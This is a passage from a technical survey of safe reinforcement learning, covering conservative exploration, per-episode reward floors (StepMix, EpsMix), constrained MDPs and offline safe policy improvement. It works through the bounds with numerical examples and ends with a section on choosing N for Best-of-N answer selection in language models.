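### Using the rewards of past policies

For policies that have already run, the rewards the learner received are more direct evidence than a model. In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues use these rewards to bound the total value of past choices, so only the new candidate needs an estimate from other data.

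With episodes, the test becomes

[ total return of past candidate episodes ] − width + L(π_k) + n · V(π_b) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b),

where n is the number of baseline episodes, k is the total number of episodes including the next one, and L(π_k) is the candidate's pessimistic value. The learner picks each policy before it sees that episode's return. The difference between the return and the policy's value is therefore zero on average, however the learner made its choice, so selection causes no bias. The differences add up to a martingale, which makes the width much smaller than the sum of separate margins for each policy.

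Suppose H = 10 and each reward lies between 0 and 1. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the total return of m candidate episodes exceeds their total value by more than

H · √( m ln(1/δ) / 2 )

with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05 this is 12.2√m. If the baseline and the candidates are all worth 5 and α = 0.1, the candidates gain 0.5 per episode on the floor. This slack overtakes the width at about 600 episodes, where the expected total return is 3,000, the width is 300 and the floor is 2,700.

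That width is valid only for a single check at a number of episodes fixed in advance. A width that is valid at every check is

ln(1/δ) / λ + λH²m / 8,

where the learner chooses the positive number λ before it starts. With λ = 0.02, this is 150 + 0.25m. It is also 300 at 600 episodes, so the slack overtakes it at the same point. A union bound with shrinking shares is valid at every check too, but the slack takes about 4,000 episodes to overtake it.

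| Candidate episodes | Slack | Width for a single check | Straight line, valid at every check | Union bound, valid at every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 122 | 175 | 252 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 699 |
| 2,400 | 1,200 | 600 | 750 | 1,512 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,224 | 2,650 | 3,310 |

The learner can try candidates before it reaches 600 episodes, because it can make up the difference with baseline episodes. In the gridworld, the model-based margins kept every pessimistic value at zero, so a learner at α = 0.1 would need 900 baseline episodes for a hundred candidates.

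With the straight-line width, the learner also counts the first candidates' returns as zero. But if those returns average close to 5, it needs only about 290 baseline episodes in total, all before the 33rd candidate. After that, each candidate episode adds 4.75 to the counted total and only 4.5 to the floor. This holds even if the learner counts each new candidate's return as zero until that candidate has run. The test then needs no off-policy evaluation, so it could provide a valid safety guarantee for neural-network policies, which the bootstrap and ensemble tests do not.

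Observed rewards are not always the better choice. In linear bandits, the width from observed rewards grows as √n after n non-baseline rounds, while the model-based width grows as √(dn), where d is the number of features. But Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that the test using observed rewards is always less strict, and its regret bound is of the same order. They simulated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where their complete algorithm had the smallest advantage. Using observed rewards alone reduced regret by 43% compared with Conservative UCB. In a similar comparison with 100 features, it made no significant difference in the least favourable problem but helped on average.

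Their algorithm also tests every action and plays the one with the highest optimistic value among those that pass. This needs no further correction because the bounds already cover all actions. Testing every action raised the reduction in regret from 43% to 51%.

Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the condition only at fixed intervals. The learner can then count in advance the surplus that the baseline would add before the next check. With checks every 1,000 rounds, α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 0.5 per round, the learner could earn nothing for the first 100 rounds and still meet the condition by running the baseline for the other 900. The condition may fail between checks, so this suits only an operator who can tolerate temporary losses.

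The argument from observed returns depends on resets between episodes. In a continuing task, the rewards depend on the states the learner reached, while the conservative condition averages over all the states it might have reached. The width would therefore need to include an allowance for each policy's bias.

### Results for one-step decisions

Other recent work on adaptive data mostly concerns one-step decisions. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, combine a model of the rewards with importance weights. They update the model as the data arrive and apply it to each record before updating on that record. The usual method, cross-fitting, fits the model on some parts of the data and applies it to the rest. This relies on independent records, but in an adaptive experiment the later records depend on the earlier ones.

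A bound on the mean squared error for a finite number of records differs from a lower bound on a policy's value. If the root mean squared error is 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.45 of the true value with at least 95% probability. The bound on the mean squared error also depends on the true reward function and the noise, which the learner does not know.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) gives each policy in a finite set its own confidence sequence, whose bounds are valid at every time, and divides the error probability equally among the policies. The method discards a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. In data from an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, after about 1,000 users it ruled out two of eight ways to reduce the spread of misinformation. Three had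 not been ruled out by the end.

The lower ends of these sequences could serve as the pessimistic values in a one-step switching test. However, the method assumes that policy values do not change over time and that the logging policy gives nonzero probability to every action a candidate might take. Molitor notes that UCB-style algorithms can violate the second assumption by giving some actions zero probability.

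A learner could extend the method to longer episodes by treating each episode as a single decision, but this would bring back the very large weights of whole-episode importance sampling.

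## Requiring every episode to clear the floor

The conservative condition applies to a running total, so good episodes can offset a very bad one. With α = 0.1, nine episodes of the baseline policy allow a policy with zero value in the tenth. If each episode is one patient's treatment, the tenth patient bears the whole loss.

The same problem arises with limits on cost, as Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*. If an algorithm adds up its violations and counts episodes below the limit as negative violations, it can alternate between policies above and below the limit and still have a total violation of zero.

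Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring

P( V(π_k) ≥ γ for every episode k ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where γ is the floor for a single episode. The difference κ = V(π_b) − γ is the amount of value the learner may give up in each episode. If γ is (1 − α) V(π_b), then κ is α V(π_b) as before, but the learner can no longer save it for later. An untried candidate with a pessimistic value of zero can't run for a whole episode, however long the learner waits, so the learner has to explore in smaller amounts.

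### StepMix

The algorithm of Li and colleagues, StepMix, builds H + 1 candidates in each episode. Each follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h running from 0 to H. StepMix then computes a lower bound on the value of each. In an episode of three steps, the bounds might be:

| Baseline steps (h) | Policy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Optimistic throughout | 0.6 |
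| 1 | Baseline, then two optimistic steps | 1.9 |
| 2 | Two baseline steps, then one optimistic step | 2.4 |
| 3 | Baseline throughout | 2.5 |

Suppose the floor is 2.2. StepMix takes the candidate with the fewest baseline steps that clears the floor (h = 2) and mixes it with its neighbour just below the floor (h = 1). The riskier neighbour gets a weight of

(2.4 − 2.2) / (2.4 − 1.9) = 0.4.

These two candidates differ only at step 2, so the learner follows the baseline at step 1 and the optimistic policy at step 3. At step 2, it follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.4 and the baseline with probability 0.6. The lower bound for this mixture is 0.4 · 1.9 + 0.6 · 2.4 = 2.2, which equals the floor.

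The value of a mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' values here because the policies differ at a single step. They reach that step with the same state probabilities and behave identically afterwards. Mixing at several steps can produce a policy that is worse than either original. Suppose an episode has two steps and gives a reward of 1 only if the learner chooses the same direction twice. Always going left and always going right each have a value of 1, but choosing between them at random at each step has a value of only 0.5.

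StepMix needs the floor as an input, but not the baseline's value. It estimates that value from data, as it does for any other policy, and runs the baseline if no candidate clears the floor. A learner given the baseline's value could start exploring at once. Suppose the baseline is worth 2.6 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Taking a different action at the last step then loses at most 1, so the learner could do this with probability 0.4, without any data, and still guarantee a value of at least 2.2.

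### The cost of the stricter floor

The number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the fully optimistic policy has a limit that depends on the length of the run only through logarithms. In each of these episodes, the lower bound for the policy it runs is no higher than γ, which is κ below the baseline's value. But the best policy that starts with the same baseline steps is worth at least as much as the baseline. The learner's uncertainty must therefore be at least κ each time. As in the earlier count of baseline episodes, the total uncertainty over n such episodes grows roughly as C√n, so

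κn ≤ C√n, and therefore n ≤ C²/κ².

Li and colleagues use this argument to prove a regret bound of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ ( 1/κ² + S/κ ),

up to logarithms, where Δ₀ is the gap between the best policy and the baseline. The first term is the best possible for a learner with no floor at all, and the others hardly grow with K. Li and colleagues describe the last term as matching the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant. This is too generous when the gap is large, because that lower bound has 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) in place of 1/κ² + S/κ. With κ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 2, 1/κ² alone is five times as large.

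The constants are also so large that, for five states, five actions and three steps, the proof's upper limit on the number of episodes before StepMix settles on the optimistic policy is more than 10¹⁶. Because the margins are wide, no lower bound could reach 2.2 in the first 200,000 episodes with δ = 0.05 and all five states about equally common, even if every reward were 1.

### Drawing one policy per episode

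EpsMix, from the same paper, is simpler. Before each episode, it draws either the optimistic policy or the baseline and follows it to the end. With the bounds in the table, it would pick the optimistic policy with probability

(2.5 − 2.2) / (2.5 − 0.6) = 0.16.

The regret bound is of the same order, but the condition now holds only on average over the draw. About one episode in six would follow a policy that might be worth only 0.6, which is hard to justify to the patient treated under it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may be below the floor.

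The objection also applies to StepMix, but less strongly. Because its two candidates differ at only one step, choosing between them at that step produces the same distribution of episodes as choosing at the start. In the example, 40% of episodes effectively follow the policy whose lower bound is 1.9. This policy departs from an acceptable one at only a single step, which limits the harm, but the difference may still be large if that step can lead into a pit.

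### A baseline learned from records

When an organisation has records of how its staff acted but no written policy, StepMix can use a baseline that a pessimistic offline algorithm learns from those records. The theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/κ̄² recorded episodes, where κ̄ is half the difference between the value of the staff's policy and the floor. Half of that difference covers errors in the learned baseline, and the other half remains for exploration.

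Li and colleagues tried this on a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps, using 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes and a floor of 2.2. For this problem, the formula gives a requirement of at least 38,000 episodes, before constant and logarithmic factors. Learning was still almost as good as with a known baseline, so the requirement is probably much stricter than this task needs.

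The main experiments used problems of the same size and a baseline that chose actions at random but favoured those with high long-term value. Over ten trials, StepMix and EpsMix stayed with the baseline at first, then moved to the optimal policy without falling below the floor. An unconstrained optimistic algorithm also found the optimal policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. EpsMix was slightly faster than StepMix, and a higher floor delayed both.

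### Limits on a separate cost

A reward floor is a special case of a constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. If the cost at each step is 1 minus the reward and the limit is H − γ, this constraint is the per-episode floor.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents OptPess-LP, which meets the limit in every episode with high probability, given a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. The algorithm adds a margin to the estimated costs and picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that still satisfy the limit. In *DOPE* (2021), Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues found that OptPess-LP is so pessimistic about cost that it runs the baseline for long stretches. Their algorithm,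 also called DOPE, adds the same kind of margin to costs but is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, which makes more exploratory policies eligible.

Li and colleagues compared all four algorithms on a problem with four states, two actions and three steps. None fell below the floor. DOPE was the first to switch away from the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, while OptPess-LP never switched.

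The theoretical bounds differ as well. If κ is the slack between the baseline's cost and the limit, the main terms are:

| Algorithm | Main term of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √(H⁶S³AK) / κ |
| DOPE | √(H⁶S²AK) / κ |
| DOPE+ | √(H⁵S²AK) / κ |
| StepMix and EpsMix | √(H³SAK) |

With their algorithm DOPE+, Yu and colleagues obtained narrower cost margins by accounting for how much values vary. They also found a gap in DOPE's proof, which requires margins that never grow as data arrive, and showed that slightly wider margins close the gap.

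For the first three algorithms, halving the slack doubles the main term, however long the run. With a reward floor, the best policy is at least κ above the floor, so the learner can run it freely once its estimates are good enough. But with a separate cost, the best permitted policy may be exactly at the limit. The pessimistic estimate of its cost then stays above the limit while any uncertainty remains, so the learner must keep mixing it with a safer policy.

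### Finding a safer fallback

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reduces this dependence on the baseline. In its setting, the losses that the learner tries to minimise can change arbitrarily between episodes, while the transition probabilities and the cost distribution stay fixed.

They start from S-OPS, an existing algorithm that, like EpsMix, draws one policy per episode. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the baseline's expected cost is 9, and the pessimistic cost of an exploratory policy is 19. S-OPS must then run the baseline with probability (19 − 10)/(19 − 9) = 0.9. If the baseline's expected cost were 5, that probability would fall to 9/14, or about 0.64, and the learner could explore more than three times as often.

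Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore spends its first episodes looking for a policy with a lower cost, not a better reward. It stops when the guaranteed slack of the policy it has found is at least half of the most optimistic estimate of what any policy could achieve, and uses that policy as the new fallback. If the original slack is d and the largest possible slack is D, its regret over K episodes is of order

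√K/D + 1/(dD),

leaving out the size of the problem and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that always meets the limit can improve on how this depends on K, d and D. A poor baseline therefore adds a fixed amount of regret instead of multiplying the main term. But MA-OPS inherits the weakness of EpsMix, because the policy it draws may exceed the limit for an entire episode.

### Every round of a bandit problem

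In linear bandits, the equivalent condition requires each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline action's. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, by Lin and Moothedath, studies several related problems at once, with reward weights that share a common structure. Here the learner mixes the features of the actions themselves. During a first phase, it plays

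(1 − ρ) · (baseline action) + ρ · (random vector).

Because rewards are linear, the expected reward is the same weighted average. If the baseline earns 0.5, α is 0.1 and the random vector could earn as little as −0.5, then ρ can be at most 0.05. Averaging actions works for quantities such as a dose or a power setting, but a website can't show a visitor 95% of one advertisement and 5% of another.

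After the first phase, the learner plays the action with the highest estimated reward. It makes no further safety checks because the theorem guarantees that the estimates are accurate enough by then. This guarantee, and therefore safety in the later phases, depends on the assumption that the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner picks actions based on earlier results and so tends to violate it.

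### Limiting the shortfall at every step

A floor on the value of an episode still lets a policy do badly early on if it is expected to recover later. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this possibility too. At each step i, they compare the baseline's value from the current state, V_i(s_i), with Q_i(s_i, a_i), the value of taking the learner's action and following the baseline afterwards. The condition is

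max{ V₁ − Q₁, 0 } + … + max{ V_t − Q_t, 0 } ≤ η for every step t,

where η is the shortfall allowed per episode. An action that improves on the baseline counts as zero, so it cannot make up for a harmful one. If one action loses 2 and a later one gains 3, the whole episode looks better than the baseline, but it breaks this condition when η is 1.

The learner also recomputes the baseline after every episode, using pessimistic values based on all its data. Once it has good evidence for a treatment, it must use that treatment or something only slightly worse. With a fixed baseline, it would only ever have to meet the original standard.

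The algorithm explores with UCB-VI until its estimate of the shortfall passes η/2, then switches to the baseline for the rest of the episode. The last exploratory action can add at most another η/2, because Xu and colleagues assume that no single action loses more than that.

If the learner always explored at the start of an episode, it would never learn about states that come later. The algorithm therefore records the state where it stopped exploring. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again and then resumes exploring. Once the exploratory steps total H, they replace one full episode of UCB-VI.

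This works only if the learner can return to the recorded state. Xu and colleagues assume that every policy gets from any state to any other within half an episode on average. The shop violates this assumption, as does any process in which a patient can die. The protection also multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed amount, because the extra term in the bound grows as √K/η over K episodes.

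Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of sepsis treatment built from hospital records. The algorithm met the condition "most of the time", while UCB-VI and its conservative version from Garcelon and colleagues broke it far more often. In a simulation of HIV treatment with continuous states, a neural-network version broke the condition much less often than ordinary Q-learning and reached a similar best return (3.72 to 3.84 million, depending on η, compared with 3.82 million for Q-learning). The method greatly reduced harmful exploration in these tests, but it did not meet the condition with the near-certainty that the theorem guarantees.

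### Switching under a remaining cost limit

All of these algorithms learn while they act. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead train several policies on fixed records and switch between them during use. One policy maximises reward, one minimises cost, and others may fall in between. At each state, their method, CAPS, does the following:

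1. It adds the cost so far to the expected future cost of each policy's proposed action, assuming that the cost-minimising policy takes over afterwards.
2. It discards the actions whose total exceeds the limit.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the action with the lowest expected cost if none remains.

Suppose the limit is 20, the cost so far is 12, and the expected future costs of three actions are 5, 7 and 11. The totals are 17, 19 and 23, so CAPS rejects the third action. Because CAPS counts the actual cost of the run so far, it allows less expected future cost when that cost has been high by chance. StepMix sets its policy before the episode begins, so it cannot adjust to costs during the episode.

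However, checking the expected cost at each step does not keep the expected total below the limit. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000 and ends the run, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 10, so a limit of 20 allows it. If no disaster follows, the cost so far is still zero, so the same action is allowed again at the next step. Over ten steps, the expected cost is almost 100.

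The theorem of Chemingui and colleagues accounts for this by loosening the limit by ε per step, where ε is the largest difference in future cost between states that the same action could lead to. In a deterministic process, ε is zero and the limit holds exactly. In this example ε is 10,000, so the guarantee is useless.

Across 38 simulated tasks, the better version of CAPS kept its average cost within the limit in 34, compared with 19 for the best competing method. At the tightest limits tested, it did so in only 18. Chemingui and colleagues also tried estimating each policy's costs with fitted Q-evaluation. This version was safe but achieved little reward, because the cost estimates often exceeded the limit and the method fell back on the lowest-cost action. Using fitted Q-evaluation only for rewards worked about as well as the original method, probably because ranking actions requires less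 accuracy than checking a limit.

### Bad luck in a single episode

Every floor and limit in this section applies to an expected value. A policy that earns 10 in 95% of episodes and nothing in the other 5% has a value of 9.5. It clears a floor of 9, as does a policy that always earns 9.5, but it would leave about fifty in a thousand patients with nothing. The stepwise condition of Xu and colleagues also allows such failures, because it compares expected rewards from each state onwards. The anytime-competitive method of Yang, Li and colleagues limits the cost of every run, but it requires detailed advance knowledge of the process.

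An operator can come closer to a guarantee for every episode by changing what the learner measures. If the cost is 1 when an episode ends in serious harm and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of harm, and a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes may end that way. OptPess-LP and DOPE could enforce this limit without changing their tests. But it takes a lot of data to show that harm is this rare. Even with a single fixed policy, it takes about 300 episodes without harm to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%.

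## Approving a single switch from fixed records

Many organisations cannot change their policy before every episode. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records and need to decide just once whether to adopt a new policy or keep the old one. It has no running budget to manage, because it doesn't experiment on patients during the analysis. Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement. The operator sets a floor, usually the baseline's value, and an error probability δ. An algorithm then uses the records to return either a new policy or none. The probability that it returns a policy worth less than the floor must be at most δ.

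A mistake can do more harm here than in the earlier tests, because a wrongly approved policy stays in use until someone notices. When a conservative learner runs a bad candidate, the budget limits how long it can continue.

The error probability δ is also not the share of approved policies that are bad. Suppose a thousand organisations each test one candidate with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them the candidate is slightly below the floor, and the test may wrongly approve 45 of these. The other 100 candidates are better than the baseline, but the test approves only 50 of them. Then 45 of the 95 approved policies are worse than the baseline, although each test met its 5% error limit.

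### A lower bound for a policy that has never run

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives such a bound from importance sampling, with returns rescaled to between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that the importance weights can be very large. In a 20-step version of Mountain Car, the average weighted return over 100,000 recorded episodes was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Many standard confidence bounds depend on this maximum, even if no recorded episode comes near it.

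Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Like the capped weights in COPTIMIST, this can only lower the average, which is safe for a lower bound. If the capped returns of n episodes have average Ȳ and sample variance V, the policy's value is at least

Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. COPTIMIST's margin requires a bound on how much the policies differ, whereas this one uses the variance in the records. A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one removes too much of the average. The threshold must not depend on the episodes in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The best threshold for Mountain Car was about 100.

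On the same 100,000 episodes, four methods gave very different 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | 0.154 |

The next test used a simulator trained on records from a large company's website. In each episode, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times. Visitors rarely clicked, so the baseline earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the candidate earned 0.086. After two million episodes from the baseline, the lower bound on the candidate's value was 0.077. This was enough to approve the switch, but it guaranteed an improvement of less than 1% when the true improvement was 12%. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify the overhead of switching. Another three million episodes raised the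 bound to 0.0803.

Other forms of weighting can work with less data. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) weights each reward only by the actions up to that point. In a marketing problem with 100,000 episodes, this gave a lower bound 3.5% above the baseline's observed click rate, while the candidate's true advantage was about 15%.

### Splitting the records

These bounds are valid for a policy that the analyst picks without looking at the data behind the bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore split the records:

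1. Search for one candidate using a fifth of the episodes.
2. Compute a lower bound on its value from the other four fifths.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor, and keep the old policy otherwise.

The search takes the later test into account by using the training episodes to predict the lower bound that the test would give for each policy. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. For example, if the floor is 10, the search would pick a policy with an estimated value of 11 and a predicted bound of 10.4 over one with an estimated value of 12 and a predicted bound of 8.

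With few training episodes, the search often finds policies that look good by luck and then fail the test. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the two are mixed equally, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. Cross-validation on the training episodes determines how far the mixture can move from the old policy.

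Mixing also limits the importance weights. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.1, its weight in an equal mixture is at most 5.5 instead of 10. Over ten steps, the largest possible weight is about 400 times smaller. A mixture over several steps can perform worse than either policy alone, but the test evaluates the mixture itself, so this does not make a false approval more likely.

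The procedure leaves one source of error uncorrected, the estimate of the baseline's value. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to this estimate and treated it as exact. If the baseline is worth 10 but the estimate is 9.8, the test can approve a candidate worth 9.9, which is above the floor but worse than the baseline.

### Exact and approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. The bound from capped returns has an error probability of at most δ for any number of episodes. The t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which is approximately true only with many episodes. The bootstrap resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times and corrects for skewness.

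They first drew samples from a skewed distribution with a known mean and counted how often each 95% lower bound exceeded that mean. The exact bound never did in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate rose from below 5% towards 5% as the sample size grew to 2,000, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. When Thomas repeated the comparison with a million trials, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

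The approximate methods needed much less data. In Mountain Car, an improvement passed the test based on the exact bound with 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation, but never with 50. With 50 episodes, only 40 are left for the test, and the last term of the formula subtracts at least 0.22 from an average on a scale of 0 to 1. When Thomas and colleagues repeated the whole procedure as new data arrived, improvements passed the bootstrap test after as few as 50 episodes. The t-test needed more data than the bootstrap but less than the exact bound.

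The gridworld and marketing tests produced no false approvals, and the rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6%, well under the permitted 5%. One reason is that ordinary importance sampling usually underestimates a policy's value, because most data sets lack the rare episodes with very large weights.

This protection disappears if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, a common way to reduce variance. With a single recorded episode, the estimate is that episode's return, whatever the candidate would have done. When the policies have little overlap, the estimate can therefore stay close to the baseline's value. Thomas points out that the bound may then apply only to the better of the two policies. A bad candidate would still usually fail a test that required it to beat the baseline. But if the baseline has a value of 10 and the operator accepts 9, a candidate with a value of 6 could pass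 with a bound of 9.5.

With 200 Mountain Car episodes in total, a single switch achieved an average return of about 0.6, while repeated switches achieved 0.7 to 0.86 because later episodes came from better policies. An organisation that wants one error limit for the whole series of switches still needs to correct for repeated testing.

### Departing from the baseline only where data suffice

A test of the whole policy can reject a useful change in one state because the records are thin in another. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) describes a method, SPIBB, that avoids this by limiting where the new policy can differ from the baseline. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold N, the new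 policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold, using a model fitted to the records.

Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the records contain 500, 300 and 40 examples of them. With N = 200, C keeps its probability of 0.2, and the better of A and B gets the remaining 0.8. An overestimate of C's value therefore cannot make the new policy choose C more often.

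Laroche and colleagues found that SPIBB was safer and performed better on average than existing methods on randomly generated problems. A variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it worked even better in practice.

SPIBB's guarantee allows some loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's. For a problem with S states, A actions and discount factor γ, a sufficient threshold is

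N = 32 V_max² ln(8S²A²/δ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ),

where V_max is the largest possible discounted value. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, print this formula with ζ in place of ζ², but the square is necessary because the number of records cannot depend on the unit of reward.

In the shop, with monthly rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 5% of V_max, N is about 66 million for each combination of stock level and order size. Researchers therefore usually choose a much smaller threshold and calculate the loss it permits. Engelen and colleagues give a tighter formula for this loss, but the result can still be too large to be useful. With N = 200 and γ = 0.95, it is at least nine times V_max, but no two policies can differ by more than twice V_max.

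Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed in two ways. If several states share an unknown probability, their method pools the records from those states. On a grid where the chance of slipping is the same everywhere, 20 records from each of 12 squares count as 240 for each square, enough to pass a threshold of 200. They also remove an action before looking at any data if its best possible outcome is worse than the guaranteed outcome of another action.

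In simulations with 1,024 random seeds per problem, each technique reduced the data required by a factor of up to about 100 where it applied. But in three of the five problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline. Pooling made these losses larger because one wrong estimate affected many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in a rock-paper-scissors game. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak evidence of safety when ζ can be so large.

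### Abstaining where the evidence is weak

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to one-step choices between two treatments. Its algorithm uses part of the data to find the best-performing policy and others that perform almost as well. It then considers policies that abstain wherever one of these alternatives disagrees with the best one. During training, abstaining earns the average reward of the two treatments plus a small bonus, so a larger bonus leads to more abstention. The final policy follows the baseline for every patient on whom the algorithm abstains.

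The algorithm trains one candidate for each of several bonuses and tests them in turn on separate data. It divides the error probability equally among the tests and returns the first candidate whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. Each test estimates the difference between the candidate and the baseline directly, so it also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline.

Abstention makes this difference easier to measure, because patients who receive the same treatment under both policies contribute zero to it. Suppose a new policy improves the outcome by 0.2 for 10% of patients, so the average gain is 0.02. The test uses 10,000 records, and each changed decision adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy also changes treatment for the other 90%, without benefit, the standard error is 0.01. With five tests and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.02 − 0.023, which is below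 zero, so the policy fails. If the policy keeps the baseline treatment for those patients, the standard error falls to about 0.003 and the lower bound rises to about 0.013.

Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of the 2015 procedure on synthetic data. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the rate of false approvals was at or below the permitted 0.05. With 1,000 or more records, the method approved improvements more often than the alternatives and gained more from them. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The lower bound relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is approximate for any finite number of records.

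### Flexible bus routes

On a flexible bus route, the driver can leave the main road to collect passengers who have requested a stop. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound from capped returns to improve the policy for these detours. It creates many slightly altered versions of the current policy and computes a 90% lower bound for each from the same recorded trips. It trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to raise the prediction. It stops when the new policy differs too much from the old one. The new policy then runs and collects data for the next round.

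In a simulation with five fixed and four optional stops, the starting policy averaged 57.1 passengers an hour in its worst 5% of results. Hi-CoLA raised this to 63.5. The best method without a lower-bound test reached 62.0, and the repeated procedure of Thomas and colleagues reached 57.5. When the starting policy made detours at random, Hi-CoLA raised the average from 53.6 to 63.4.

These are good results, but the 90% confidence level does not apply to the policy that Hi-CoLA deploys. Each bound is valid for a policy chosen independently of the trips, but Hi-CoLA uses those same trips to search for the policy with the highest predicted bound. The network's prediction can also be wrong. Holding out some trips and using them to compute the final policy's actual bound would solve both problems.

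Kang and colleagues also simulated a real route through a medical district in Chicago. The existing policy stayed on the main road 99% of the time, so a thousand decisions would include only about ten detours, each with a weight of up to 100. Hi-CoLA still learned to serve more passengers by making detours.

### Best-of-N selection for language models

Best-of-N is a simple way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model produces N answers to a prompt, a separate scoring model rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The baseline is N = 1, which is the same as using the model normally. A larger N can make the answers worse if the scoring model has flaws, because the selected answer may be one that the scoring model overrates.

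Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use recorded answers to choose N. Ordinary importance sampling requires the probability of each answer, which companies often do not provide. But if an answer's score is higher than a fraction F of the model's other answers to the same prompt, and ties are negligible, its weight is approximately

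N · F^(N − 1).

The learner can estimate F by generating more answers and scoring them. With N = 8, an answer better than 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and a median answer has a weight of 0.06.

To choose N safely, the learner computes lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 that hold for all candidate values at once. It picks the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the probability of picking a value worse than N = 1 is at most the chosen error level, plus a term that goes to zero as the number of recorded prompts grows.

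This extra term can matter in practice. One experiment used 3,973 school mathematics problems, with one graded answer recorded for each. For Qwen3.5-4B with a weak scoring model, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so any other N lowered it. Picking the N with the highest estimated value lowered accuracy in 73% of 100 repetitions with a doubly robust estimator and in 77% with importance sampling alone. The safe rule reduced these rates to 14% and 1%.

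The 14% rate of harmful choices reflects a shortage of relevant data at large N. At N = 256, the recorded answers were equivalent to only about 25 answers from the new policy, and the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the models. Allowing N = 512 raised the rate to 33%.

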